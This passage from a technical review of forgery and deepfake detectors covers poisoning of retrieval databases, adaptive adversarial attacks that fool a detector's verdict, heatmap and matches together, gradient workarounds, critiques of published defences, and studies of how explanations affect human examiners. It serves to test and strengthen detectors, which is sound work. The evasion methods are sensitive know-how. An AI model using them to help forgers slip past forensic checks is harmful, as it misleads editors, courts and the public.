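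An attacker can also target the retrieval database, and might need far fewer altered images to change a verdict. In the earlier example, the portrait's neighbours were three fakes and two authentic photographs. If an attacker added one image labelled "real" that was close enough to displace a fake, the count would become three to two in favour of "real". SPARK-IL's verdict would change, and RAIDX's model would receive the opposite hint. In a database the size of VRAG-DFD's, one image is less than 0.01% of the entries. The planted image would affect only queries near it, whereas a backdoor can work on any picture that carries the trigger.

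None of the papers on the four systems tests poisoning of the retrieval database, and no one else appears to have published such a test for a forensic database. The closest is VRAG-DFD's test with misleading neighbours, but those were ordinary retrieval errors. An attacker would choose the most persuasive cases for a particular forgery, and could write the most persuasive descriptions. A database that keeps growing, as SPARK-IL's is meant to, also gives an attacker more opportunities to insert poisoned entries.

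Research on text retrieval shows how such an attack might work. *RAGuard* (2026) distinguishes false passages that rank above the correct one from those that appear beside it and confuse the model. In an image database, an attacker could similarly plant examples that crowd out the relevant ones or examples that only add doubt. *RAGuard* does not address a third possibility, flooding the database with irrelevant material so that useful entries no longer come up.

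*Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes how to find the planted texts after an attack. The method starts from a question the system answered wrongly and has a language model judge which of the retrieved texts could have caused the error. It sets those aside and searches again until enough harmless texts remain. A similar method might suit an image database, whose owner can delete an entry without retraining the detector. But someone must first notice that a verdict was wrong, and a forgery judged authentic may never be checked again.

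## Testing a detector against an attacker who knows it

ForgeryEraser works on detectors its user has never seen. An attacker with a copy of the detector can go further and optimise against the verdict, the heatmap and the displayed matches at once.

### One objective for the whole pipeline

Suppose a detector examines the picture with the spliced car, gives a verdict, marks the region behind it and shows the most similar patch from a reference collection. The forger wants the verdict "authentic", a harmless heatmap and an authentic patch as the closest match. If $x$ is the forged picture, the forger looks for the perturbation $\delta$ that solves

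$$\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\ell\left(f(x+\delta),\text{authentic}\right)+\lambda_1\lVert h(x+\delta)-h^{*}\rVert_2^2+\lambda_2\lVert e(x+\delta)-e_r\rVert_2^2$$

The first two terms have the same form as in the attack from *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire*. Here $f$ is the detector, $h$ is its heatmap and $h^{*}$ is a harmless heatmap, perhaps copied from an untouched photograph of a similar scene. In the third term, $e$ is the embedding of the marked region and $e_r$ is the embedding of an authentic reference that the forger chose in advance. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the importance of the last two terms, and $\varepsilon$ limits how much any pixel value can change, so that people don't notice the change.

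The forger has to make all three terms low in the same picture, because an "authentic" verdict beside a heatmap that outlines the car would still make an examiner suspicious. But if the detector shows its heatmap and matches only for pictures it flags, the forger can drop the last two terms.

### Steps without a usable gradient

Parts of the pipeline don't provide the gradient that PGD needs, but attackers have a substitute for each of the common cases.

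| Step | Problem | Substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting out the region above a threshold | The output jumps or stays constant | A steep sigmoid |
| Searching for the nearest reference | The result changes only when another reference becomes nearest | References chosen in advance |
| Clustering patches | The grouping has no usable gradient | An attack on the features that enter the clustering |
| Adding random noise | The gradient differs on every run | An average over many runs |
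| A heatmap made from gradients | ReLU has no useful second derivative | A smooth version of ReLU |

In a technique that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner introduced in 2018, the attacker runs the real step to compute the output and uses the substitute only when working backwards to compute the gradient. The final picture must also fool the real detector, since success against the substitute alone doesn't show that the attack works.

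Saving a picture can also undo an attack. Carlini and Farid's first attack on a detector of generated images changed the pixels so little that rounding them to whole brightness levels erased the changes. They then let each value change by one full level, and the altered pictures still fooled the detector after being saved as PNG or JPEG files.

### Ten broken detectors

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detectors of adversarial images from seven papers and broke them all. They considered an attacker who didn't know about the detector, one who knew everything about it, and one who knew how its developers had trained it but had neither its weights nor the exact training data.

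Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their developers had believed, even against an attacker who didn't know about the detector. One of them caught 99% of the images made with simple attacks. Against the stronger C&W attack, it caught 81% and flagged 28% of clean images.

For the attacker with full knowledge, Carlini and Wagner merged the classifier and the detector into one classifier with an extra class, "adversarial". If $Z_j$ is the classifier's score for class $j$ and $D$ is a detector score that is positive for images it flags, the score of the extra class is

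$$(D+1)\max_j Z_j$$

Suppose the highest ordinary score is 10. With $D=0.2$, the extra class has the highest score, 12, so the image counts as detected. With $D=-0.3$, the extra class scores only 7, so the image is not detected. An attack that gives a chosen ordinary class the highest score therefore evades the detector too. Against one detector, this attack worked on every MNIST digit, and the average $\ell_2$ change rose only from 2.05 without the detector to 2.31 with it.

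Another of the ten detectors closely resembles reference matching. It compares an image's embedding with those of training images in the predicted class and flags the image if the average similarity is too low. On CIFAR-10, 80% of adversarial images were more similar to the training images in their predicted class than the original image was to those in its own class, so the detector failed even against an attacker who didn't know about it.

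The detector did work on MNIST until Carlini and Wagner added this term to the attack:

$$\max\left(-\log K(x')-\tau,\;0\right)$$

Here $x'$ is the altered image. They set $\tau$ so that the term becomes zero once $x'$ fits its false class better than half of the training images do. The attack then succeeded, though the average change rose to 3.81, the level at which people begin to notice it. It also succeeded when the attacker had only 5% of the training images and the defender used the other 95%. Keeping a reference collection secret may therefore give little protection if the attacker can obtain similar images.

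One detector worked on MNIST because attacks left faint marks in the blank borders around the digits. This difference between clean and attacked images disappeared on CIFAR-10. An attacker could also leave the borders unchanged.

The most robust detector switched off random parts of the network and flagged images whose predictions varied from run to run. Carlini and Wagner's first attack failed because the detector still caught 60% of the adversarial images. They traced the failure to their loss, which varied so much in size that no setting balanced it against the size of the perturbation. They then looked for changes that would make many fixed versions of the network give the same false label, and succeeded 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10, these changes were about five times larger than those needed without the detector, but still invisible. Testing only the first attack would have made the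 detector look far stronger than it was.

Developers still used attacks that were too weak after they began to test their own defences adaptively. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen published defences whose developers had tried to include adaptive tests.

### When the terms conflict

An attack can also fail because lowering one term of its loss raises another. Suppose a picture has two pixels, the verdict loss has the gradient $a=(4,0)$, and the heatmap loss has the gradient $b=(-2,1)$. If the attacker weights the heatmap loss by $w$, the combined gradient is $(4-2w,\;w)$, and the attacker takes a small step in the opposite direction.

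With $w=1$, this step lowers the verdict loss but raises the heatmap loss, and with $w=3$ it does the reverse. Both losses fall only when $w$ is between 1.6 and 2. The gradients change as the picture changes, so a weight that works at first may stop working later. A researcher who tries only weights of 1 and 3 might conclude that no perturbation can fool both parts of the detector, even though one exists.

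Bryniarski, Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, avoid the weight altogether. Each step reduces one loss, after removing the part of its gradient that would affect the other:

$$u=a-\frac{a\cdot b}{b\cdot b}\,b$$

In the example, $a\cdot b=-8$ and $b\cdot b=5$, so $u=(4,0)+1.6\times(-2,1)=(0.8,\,1.6)$. A small step against $u$ lowers the verdict loss and leaves the heatmap loss almost unchanged, because $u$ is perpendicular to $b$. *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024) describes the method as attacking the classifier while the label is still correct and the detector while the image is still flagged.

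Bryniarski and colleagues tested four detection defences with orthogonal projected gradient descent, which removes the part of one loss term's gradient that affects the other term. Accuracy fell to 0%, and the defences detected none of the adversarial images. An attacker with three loss terms could similarly remove the parts of each term's gradient that affect either of the other two.

This method can't remove a real conflict. If $b$ were $(-2,0)$, any step that lowered one loss would raise the other, and $u$ would be zero. The conflict between a universal patch's strength and its concealment from SentiNet may be of this kind. To show that a defence relies on a real conflict, its developers need to explain why the two aims are incompatible, since a failed attack could also result from a poorly chosen weight.

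### Tramèr's reduction

Breaking a detector can take months, so it helps to have a quick check of whether its results are plausible. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) provides one. The paper treats a detector as a classifier that may also reject an image. The detector is robust at distance $\varepsilon$ for a clean image if it labels that image correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every image within $\varepsilon$ of it.

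Tramèr proved that anyone with such a detector can build a classifier that never rejects an image, is robust at distance $\varepsilon/2$, and has a robust error rate no higher than the detector's. The classifier runs the detector and uses its label if there is one. If the detector rejects the image, the classifier searches all images within $\varepsilon/2$ for one that the detector accepts and uses the detector's label for that image.

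Suppose the detector is robust to changes of up to 8 brightness levels, and an attacker has changed a photograph by up to 4. The search covers images within 4 levels of the changed photograph, so everything it finds is within 8 levels of the original, where the detector never gives a wrong label. The search always finds at least one image, because the original photograph is within range and the detector accepts it.

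Conversely, one can turn a classifier that is robust at $\varepsilon/2$ into a detector that is robust at $\varepsilon$ by rejecting every image that has a differently labelled image within $\varepsilon/2$. If we ignore computing time, the option to reject therefore at most doubles the size of the change that a model can withstand.

Tramèr used the theorem to check 14 published detectors. The sum of a detector's false positive rate, its rate of missed attacks and its ordinary error rate is an upper limit on its robust error. One CIFAR-10 detector had rates of 20%, 19% and 5% for $\ell_2$ changes of up to 4, which implies a robust accuracy of at least 56%. By the theorem, there would be a classifier with 56% accuracy under changes of up to 2, but the best classifier known at the time reached 10%.

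For 12 of the 14 detectors, the published results implied a classifier far more robust than any that existed, though none of the papers mentioned this. Most of these detectors had been tested only against fixed attacks, and later attacks broke many of them completely. Results for defences with mathematical guarantees agreed much better with the theorem. On CIFAR-10, one certified detector had a robust accuracy of 37% against perturbations of up to 8/255, and the best certified classifier had 39% at up to 4/255.

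The theorem doesn't prove that the 12 results were wrong. The classifier it constructs is impractical because it has to search an enormous number of images, and unlimited computing time could conceivably make robust classification easier. Tramèr considers this unlikely because a lack of data seems to limit robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power does.

The proof also requires a distance measure that satisfies the triangle inequality. Patch size is usually measured by the number of adjoining pixels the patch covers, which does not satisfy this inequality, so the theorem does not apply to SentiNet and similar detectors. The theorem also covers only labels, not whether a heatmap or a match stays the same.

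### Attacks on a detector of generated images

Carlini and Farid's main target was a network that other researchers had trained on 720,000 real and generated images. The generated images all came from ProGAN, but the network also recognised images from ten other generators. Its AUC stayed above 0.94 after compression and blurring, so it looked robust by the usual forensic standards, but the attacks had a much larger effect.

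| Attack | Access to the detector | AUC before | AUC after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest-order bit changed in up to 40% of pixels | Full | 0.966 | 0.27 |
| Lowest-order bit changed in any pixel | Full | 0.966 | 0.0005 |
| One visible patch, used on every fake | Full | 0.966 | 0.085 |
| One altered generator setting, used for every fake | Full | 0.99 | 0.17 |
| Perturbations computed on a substitute | None | 0.96 | 0.22 |

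Computing a perturbation took less than a tenth of a second per image. The patch covered about 1% of the image and needed no further computation once Carlini and Farid had made it.

The altered generator setting might evade a network trained to find or remove added noise. The generator, StyleGAN, has separate inputs for high-level features and for details such as freckles. Carlini and Farid found one setting of the second input that made its portraits pass as real. StyleGAN generates the whole picture with this setting, so the attacker doesn't add noise to an existing image.

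The detector was also far more fragile than a classifier of everyday objects. An $\ell_2$ change of 0.02 reduced its true positive rate to 50% at a false positive rate of 5%. Reducing an object classifier of the same design to chance performance took a change more than 16 times larger. When Carlini and Farid averaged the perturbations for 2,000 fakes, the average followed the 8×8 grid of JPEG compression. They suspected, but did not confirm, that the detector had learned a difference in compression between the real and fake training images. If so, a detector can pass tests on many generators while relying partly on how the images were compressed.

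A forger can adapt a picture only to detectors that exist when the picture is made, so an archive can check its photographs again every few years with newer detectors. This helps much less on social media because, as Carlini and Farid point out, a fake there may do its damage within hours.

More recent detectors have not solved the problem, as ForgeryEraser's results against six of them show.

### Removing the noise before localization

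Peng and colleagues placed a cleaning network, the Adversarial Noise Suppression Module (ANSM), before existing localizers. For a picture $X$, ANSM computes a counter-perturbation $S(X)$ and gives the localizer $X+S(X)$ in place of $X$.

Peng and colleagues first trained ANSM to clean attacked forgeries so that the localizer's internal features matched those from before the attack. They then trained it to restore the localizer's original mask. Matching features worked much better than matching pixels. Before the mask training, the localizer CoDE kept 91.1% of its normal F1 under FGSM with feature matching and 50.6% with pixel matching.

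Across all six attacks, CoDE kept 2.6% to 24.3% of its F1 without ANSM and 94.7% to 99.7% with it, although FGSM was the only attack used in training. With ANSM, CoDE lost about 5% of its F1 on unattacked forgeries. The test sets contained only forged pictures, so the results don't show whether ANSM causes false marks on authentic ones.

Some of the recovered scores are suspiciously high. On one dataset, CoDE's F1 was 0.723 on the original forgeries but 0.783 after an FGSM attack followed by cleaning. Adding noise and then removing it should not make a picture easier to analyse. A possible explanation is that FGSM computes its noise from the true mask, so the noise itself may reveal where the forgery is. The C&W attack used an empty mask as its target instead, which would give no such clue, and the F1 after cleaning was 0.680.

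Peng and colleagues describe their attacks as white-box because the attacker knew everything about the localizer. But the attacker computed the noise as if ANSM were absent. ANSM is an ordinary neural network with usable gradients, so an adaptive attacker could run PGD through both networks by minimising

$$\ell\left(V\left(x+\delta+S(x+\delta)\right),\,\text{empty mask}\right)$$

where $V$ is the localizer. Peng and colleagues report no such attack. Their results show that ANSM can remove noise computed against the localizer alone, but not that it withstands noise computed against both networks.

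### ForensicsSAM and its noise detector

*ForensicsSAM* builds a defence into the localizer, which is based on the public model Segment Anything (SAM). A small network scores each picture for adversarial noise. If the score is above 0.5, the system switches on extra weights that Peng and colleagues trained to correct the noise's effect on the features.

The main tests used four attacks, each with changes of up to 8 or 12 brightness levels. The table gives the range of average F1 over these eight settings, with three other localizers for comparison.

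| Localizer | F1 without attack | F1 under attack | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoSAM | 0.626 | 0.244–0.260 | 0.366–0.382 |
| FakeShield | 0.587 | 0.260–0.284 | 0.303–0.327 |
| SAFIRE | 0.572 | 0.316–0.390 | 0.182–0.256 |
| ForensicsSAM | 0.753 | 0.630–0.660 | 0.093–0.123 |

These losses come from the paper's tables. Its text gives slightly different ranges, 0.095 to 0.123 for ForensicsSAM and 0.378 to 0.400 for AutoSAM. Either way, ForensicsSAM lost much less than the others. But simply blurring the picture recovered part of AutoSAM's loss under one of the attacks, raising its F1 from 0.256 to 0.465.

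All four attacks used only SAM's public image encoder and pushed a picture's features away from their original values. They didn't use ForensicsSAM's own weights, and they weren't designed to fool its noise detector.

A separate experiment came closer to testing an attacker who knows the detector. The attack computed noise against the public network that the noise detector started out as, then added it to the pictures. The noise detector was still right 99.9% of the time, and F1 was 0.649 on pictures that carried both kinds of noise. But training had changed the network's weights, so noise computed for the public version might not work on the trained one. The paper reports no attack that uses the trained noise detector's gradients, and none on the whole system.

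An attacker could get around the threshold at 0.5, even though it has no useful gradient. The extra weights stay off while the noise score is below 0.5, and without them the localizer's F1 under attack was only 0.246. The attacker therefore has to keep the noise score low while erasing the mask, and orthogonal steps are designed to pursue two aims like these at once. It is unknown whether this would succeed, but the protection depends almost entirely on the noise detector.

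At 12 brightness levels, the noise detector missed about 0.1% of attacked pictures and flagged 0.2% of clean ones. The system's ordinary error rate in separating real from forged pictures was 18.3%. If the detector's results held against every attack and the system rejected every picture with a high noise score, its robust accuracy would be at least 81.4%. By Tramèr's calculation, a forgery classifier, however impractical, would then exist with that accuracy under any change of up to 6 levels. In Carlini and Farid's experiments, changes of a single level were enough to reverse a detector's ranking almost completely. *ForensicsSAM* doesn't claim such an advance, and tests with four attacks on a public encoder are not enough to establish one.

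### What an attack does to the flags

A detector's usefulness also depends on the share $\pi$ of pictures that are manipulated. If $t$ is the true positive rate and $f$ is the false positive rate, the share of flags that are correct is

$$\frac{\pi t}{\pi t+(1-\pi)f}$$

The table applies this to 10,000 pictures, of which 100 are manipulated. In the last row, an attack has reduced the true positive rate to 20%.

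| True positive rate | False positive rate | Manipulated pictures flagged | Clean pictures flagged | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| 95% | 1% | 95 | 99 | 49% |
| 95% | 0.1% | 95 | about 10 | 91% |
| 20% | 5% | 20 | 495 | 4% |

Lowering the false positive rate helps far more than catching the last few manipulated images. Carlini and Farid set their threshold at a 5% false positive rate, which they noted was high given how rare synthetic images were.

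The attack also makes an "authentic" verdict less informative. Before the attack, 5 of the 9,410 unflagged pictures are manipulated, or 0.05%. After it, 80 of 9,485 are, or 0.84%, which is only slightly below the 1% of all pictures that are manipulated. The rate may be higher than this average where forgers have the most to gain, because they also have the most reason to attack the detector.

### A checklist for a credible test

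The following list combines Carlini and Wagner's recommendations with precautions against the later failures.

- Use strong iterative attacks, and check that they succeed when the limit on the change is very loose. If they don't, the attack is probably faulty.
- Give the attacker every component, including any noise detector or cleaning network, and attack the heatmap and the match as well as the verdict.
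- Approximate the steps that have no usable gradient, then test the saved image file on the real system.
- Try several losses and weights, as well as steps that follow one loss at a time. Count the detector as beaten on a picture if any of these attacks succeeds.
- Test attacks that make authentic pictures look forged, and attacks computed on a substitute.
- Use several datasets that include authentic pictures, and report the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 1% or less.
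- For perturbations with a norm limit, work out what the result would imply for an ordinary classifier at half the distance.
- Publish the code so that other people can try to break the detector.

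## What human examiners gain from heatmaps and examples

Most detectors that explain their verdicts leave the final decision to a person. Studies of these explanations measure three outcomes: whether people like them, whether people decide more accurately with them, and whether people notice when the detector is wrong. A good result on one doesn't imply a good result on the others. For example, someone who always copies a detector that is right 90% of the time will also be right 90% of the time, but will notice none of its errors.

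### Heatmaps on faces

*The Value of AI Guidance in Human Examination of Synthetically-Generated Faces* (Boyd, Tinsley and colleagues, 2022) reports a controlled experiment with 1,260 people. Each person classified 18 faces as real or synthetic without help, then another 18 with the detector's verdict, a heatmap, or both. Average accuracy was about 56% without help, and a heatmap did not raise it, whether shown alone or with the verdict. The verdict alone raised it to 59%, or 61% when it came from a better detector that had learned to focus on the areas people look at. That detector's heatmaps were closer to the areas participants marked themselves, but they didn't improve accuracy either.

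When people saw a heatmap beside the detector's verdict, they agreed with the detector more often but were less accurate than when they saw the verdict alone. The heatmap apparently made both correct and incorrect verdicts more persuasive.

The detectors were too weak for this to be a fair test of heatmaps in general. On the images in a follow-up experiment, their accuracy was only about 50% and 60%. Two thirds of the faces were synthetic, so answering "synthetic" every time would have scored 67%, well above the participants' average.

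In the follow-up, Boyd and colleagues replaced the detector with invented verdicts that were right 90% of the time. Participants' accuracy was 63%, or 65% when they knew how accurate the verdicts were, though copying the verdicts would have given 90%. When the verdicts were right only 10% of the time, participants mostly relied on their own judgment and scored 57%. Participants could evidently tell good advice from bad to some extent, but made little use of the good advice.

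Later studies disagree about whether visual explanations improve accuracy. *The impact of neural network visualizations on user decision making* (2025), a master's thesis from Brno University of Technology, compared people who saw no AI output, a detector's score, or the score with a heatmap from a variant of Grad-CAM. The unaided group had an F1 of 67%, and neither kind of help improved it significantly overall. *Understanding the Role of Visual Explanations in Human-AI Collaborations* (2026) tested 381 UK residents on deepfake faces and found that visual explanations significantly raised accuracy and trust. But participants still often accepted the detector's wrong advice and rejected its correct advice, so the explanations did not make them better at deciding when to rely on it.

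Written explanations can have a similar effect. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people relied on an AI's predictions more when a language model explained them. Much of the increase came when the prediction was wrong, and overall accuracy hardly changed.

### Matched patches

Matched examples have done better than heatmaps in some experiments, though these used images of birds and everyday objects. *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen, 2022) compared ordinary nearest neighbours with neighbours chosen by matching patches. Ordinary neighbours can resemble a picture for irrelevant reasons. In one example, a classifier labelled an ibex photographed against a blue sky "parachute" because the photo's nearest neighbours also showed clouds and sky.

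The patch-matching classifier CHM-Corr takes the 50 most similar training images and re-ranks them by the similarity of their five best-matching patches. It then predicts the most common label among the top 20. The user sees up to five of these images, with boxes around the matched patches.

About 60 people tested each method on each set of pictures. They saw a picture with the classifier's label and confidence, and decided whether the label was right. Half the labels were wrong. The table gives the results for bird species, in percent.

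| Explanation | Overall accuracy | Right labels accepted | Wrong labels rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.5 | 89.9 | 41.2 |
| Nearest neighbours | 64.8 | about 96 | 33.2 |
| Neighbours with matched patches | 69.7 | 86.0 | 53.5 |

Showing people ordinary nearest neighbours made them trust the label more, even when it was wrong. Matched patches made them more critical, so they caught more wrong labels but also rejected more correct ones.

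These groups saw different pictures and labels, because each classifier makes its own mistakes. A fairer comparison showed people CHM-Corr's neighbours with and without the boxes. Accuracy on birds was 65.7% without the boxes and 69.7% with them. On familiar objects from ImageNet, the boxes made no real difference, with accuracy at 77.6% without them and 77.2% with them. People who saw no explanation did best on these objects, at 81.6%.

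The benefit also depends on how often the classifier errs. If it were right 85% of the time and people accepted and rejected labels at the same rates as in the experiment, their accuracy would be about 81% with matched patches, 83% with no explanation and 87% with ordinary neighbours. People shown ordinary neighbours would score highest because they trust the classifier most and most of its labels would be right. Matched patches would still be preferable if missing an error did much more harm than questioning a correct label, as it might for a newspaper about to publish a forged photograph.

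Matched patches may help less with forgeries than with birds, because people often can't see the traces of editing.

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested explanations from Grad-CAM, ProtoPNet and two other methods on nearly 1,000 participants. The participants found 60% of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing. Using only the explanations, they picked the correct prediction out of four about 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. They still preferred a model with explanations, and would switch to one without them only if it was 6.2% to 10.9% more accurate.

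*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that this study sorted the prototypes by class and hid their similarity values, so participants did not see the comparison as the network makes it. Kim and colleagues had simplified the display after pilot studies. ProtoPNet's full explanation of one prediction contains ten prototypes with their source images, heatmaps, scores and weights, probably too much for most people to take in.

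### LayLens and the reconstructed original

*LayLens* (Narang, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes a web tool that explains to non-experts why a picture may be fake. An existing detector, FakeShield, marks suspicious regions and writes a technical explanation. A vision-language model rewrites the explanation in plain words and drafts an instruction for undoing the edit. An image editor follows the instruction, and the user compares the result with the uploaded picture by moving a slider.

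Fifteen people used the tool on ten manipulated images. They found the side-by-side view helpful in 69.3% of cases and preferred the simplified explanation to the technical one in 65.3%. They rated the simplified explanations significantly clearer and easier to understand, but not significantly more accurate. Twelve of the 15 felt more confident about spotting deepfakes in future.

The study measures only what people liked. Every image was manipulated, so a participant who called everything fake would have made no mistakes. The rise in confidence isn't necessarily good. *Fooling the Mind Twice* (Hashmi, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) tested 110 people on audiovisual deepfakes and found that their confidence exceeded their accuracy by about 12 percentage points. Corrective feedback raised accuracy on one set of videos from 63.3% to 68.0%, but people remained overconfident.

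The reconstruction is also only an estimate of the original, because the forged picture no longer contains the covered pixels. If a forger pastes a car over a stretch of road, the road may have been empty or the car may now hide a cyclist, and either original could lead to the same forgery. The image editor fills the gap with something plausible, guided by an instruction that depends on the detector's prediction of what changed.

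If the detector wrongly marks a real car as pasted, the editor may produce a convincing picture of the road without the car. A user could take this picture as confirmation that the car was pasted, although it adds no evidence. LayLens's study included no authentic pictures, so it could not show how often this happens.

### XPlainVerse and its challenge

In *XPlainVerse*, Narang, Kuckreja and colleagues (2026) assembled 470,000 real and 530,000 manipulated images. Each manipulated image has a detailed explanation for technical users and a simple one for everyone else. For a construction crane added to a street scene, the simple explanation compares the crane to a sticker and points out that its base doesn't touch the ground.

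Ten people from the researchers' own institutions completed seven rating tasks, with 8 to 30 images per comparison. They judged how real the images looked, how well the edits had worked, and the quality, readability and usefulness of the explanations. When they compared detailed machine-written explanations with human-written ones, they preferred the machine-written ones in 61.8% of comparisons and the human-written ones in 30.0%. For technical analysis, 73.9% of ratings favoured the detailed version and 7.5% the simple one. But for ordinary users, 46.5% favoured the simple version and 38.3% the detailed one.

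These ratings don't show that a detector could write such explanations for a new picture. The models that wrote them had the original photograph, the editing instruction and a list of the visible differences, none of which an examiner would normally have. The study also didn't measure whether the explanations helped people tell real images from fake ones.

People don't fully agree on the evidence even when they can see the original image. When five people independently explained the same ten fakes, their agreement averaged 0.50 on which parts of the image were suspicious (EntityScore) and 0.44 on what was wrong with them (EvidenceScore). Both are F1 scores, but they count parts and claims instead of pixels. For example, an explanation with four claims, two of which appear in a three-claim reference explanation, scores 0.57.

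XPlainVerse also shows that a fluent explanation is little evidence that the detector is working. One vision-language model trained on the collection had an F1 of 96% for detecting fakes from familiar sources but 25% on the test set, which emphasised newer generators. A standard measure of similarity in meaning between its explanations and the references fell only from 0.70 to 0.64. EvidenceScore fell proportionally much more, from 0.36 to 0.20.

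*Explainable Deepfake Detection Challenge* (Narang, Kuckreja and colleagues, 2026) describes a related competition at ACM Multimedia 2026, a research conference. Entrants had to classify 200,000 hidden test images and write both kinds of explanation for each. Detection and explanation each counted for half of the final score. The challenge drew 138 registrations, and the organisers ranked five finalists. The winner scored 0.942 for detection but only 0.528 on EntityScore and 0.421 on EvidenceScore. Software did all the scoring, and the organisers left it to future work to study whether the explanations help users.

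### ProtoExplorer and forensic experts

ProtoExplorer is a tool built around DPNet's prototypes for professional examiners. It plots the "pristine" and "manipulated" scores for every frame of a video and shows how much each prototype contributes over time. An examiner can zoom in on a few suspicious seconds, find the prototypes that contributed most, and see which pixels produced each match. The tool displays prototypes as short clips, still frames or maps of movement.

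An examiner who finds a prototype unhelpful can delete it or replace it with another training patch. ProtoExplorer then retrains only the network's last layer, which takes at most a few seconds, and shows how the change affected accuracy and coverage of the face.

De Leeuw den Bouter and colleagues evaluated the tool with five video experts from the Netherlands Forensic Institute, each with more than nine years' experience there. The experts thought aloud as they worked through four tasks in individual sessions of 90 to 110 minutes. They gave further interviews after the researchers revised the tool. Two of the researchers also worked at the institute, so the evaluation was not fully independent.

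The experts liked being able to choose a range of frames and compare the scores for both classes. They were less satisfied with the matches. Some prototypes were nearly identical, and the set did not cover the whole face. A prototype and the patch it matched sometimes showed different facial areas, possibly because DPNet also compares movement, which the experts found hard to interpret. One expert replaced three near-duplicates with more varied prototypes, and accuracy rose slightly.

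The evaluation shows that a skilled examiner can find and remove weak prototypes. It didn't measure whether the experts judged videos more accurately with the tool or whether they noticed the tool's mistakes.

Editing the prototypes also creates a problem for evidence. In the sessions, the experts analysed a disputed video, changed the prototypes and analysed the same video again. In a real case, an examiner could keep making changes, perhaps without realising it, until the tool supported their first impression. It would be safer to finalise the prototypes before opening the disputed video and to record every earlier change.

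### Justifying a finding

The experts said that to defend a decision in court, they must show that they examined every part of the face, including the eyebrows, mouth, teeth and hairline. One said that an examiner ultimately needs to state which frames are suspicious and where in the frame the manipulation is visible. A matched example can help by directing the examiner to a place and suggesting a flaw to look for, but the examiner then has to find the flaw in the disputed picture itself.

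On its own, the match establishes only that the network gave two patches similar embeddings. To claim that it influenced the verdict, the examiner needs a faithfulness test such as deleting the region. To claim that it indicates forgery, they need to know how often authentic pictures produce an equally close match. Forensic scientists often express this as a likelihood ratio:

$$\mathrm{LR}=\frac{P(\text{match}\mid\text{forged})}{P(\text{match}\mid\text{authentic})}$$

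Suppose a match this close occurs in 60% of forged pictures and 12% of authentic ones, so the ratio is 5. If other evidence had put the probability of forgery at 50%, the match would raise it to 83%. If only one picture in 100 from that source is forged, the match would raise the probability from 1% to about 5%. The 60% and 12% rates should come from pictures similar to the disputed one in subject, camera and compression, and the examiner should not have used those pictures to choose the prototypes.

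This calculation also assumes that nobody attacked the detector. An attack can falsify the verdict and the explanation together, so an explanation that agrees with the verdict adds less evidence than a check that doesn't share the detector's features, such as a comparison with the camera's sensor fingerprint.

An examiner's opinion is also more independent if they record it before seeing the detector's output. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) finds that combining separate human and AI judgments, instead of showing people the AI's advice, can improve accuracy. Its data include judgments of 54 videos, half of them deepfakes, by people and by a detector that was right 78% of the time.

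An editor deciding whether to publish can often ask the photographer for the original file or search for earlier copies of the picture. People seem to value such material. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a fact-checking experiment with 208 people, most participants rated the underlying evidence as the most useful information, whether or not the AI's advice was right. If the search turns up the photograph from which a forger copied the car, or the same street scene without it, the editor can compare the pixels directly. Either photograph is much stronger evidence than a similar training patch or a generated reconstruction, though the editor must still establish which version came first.
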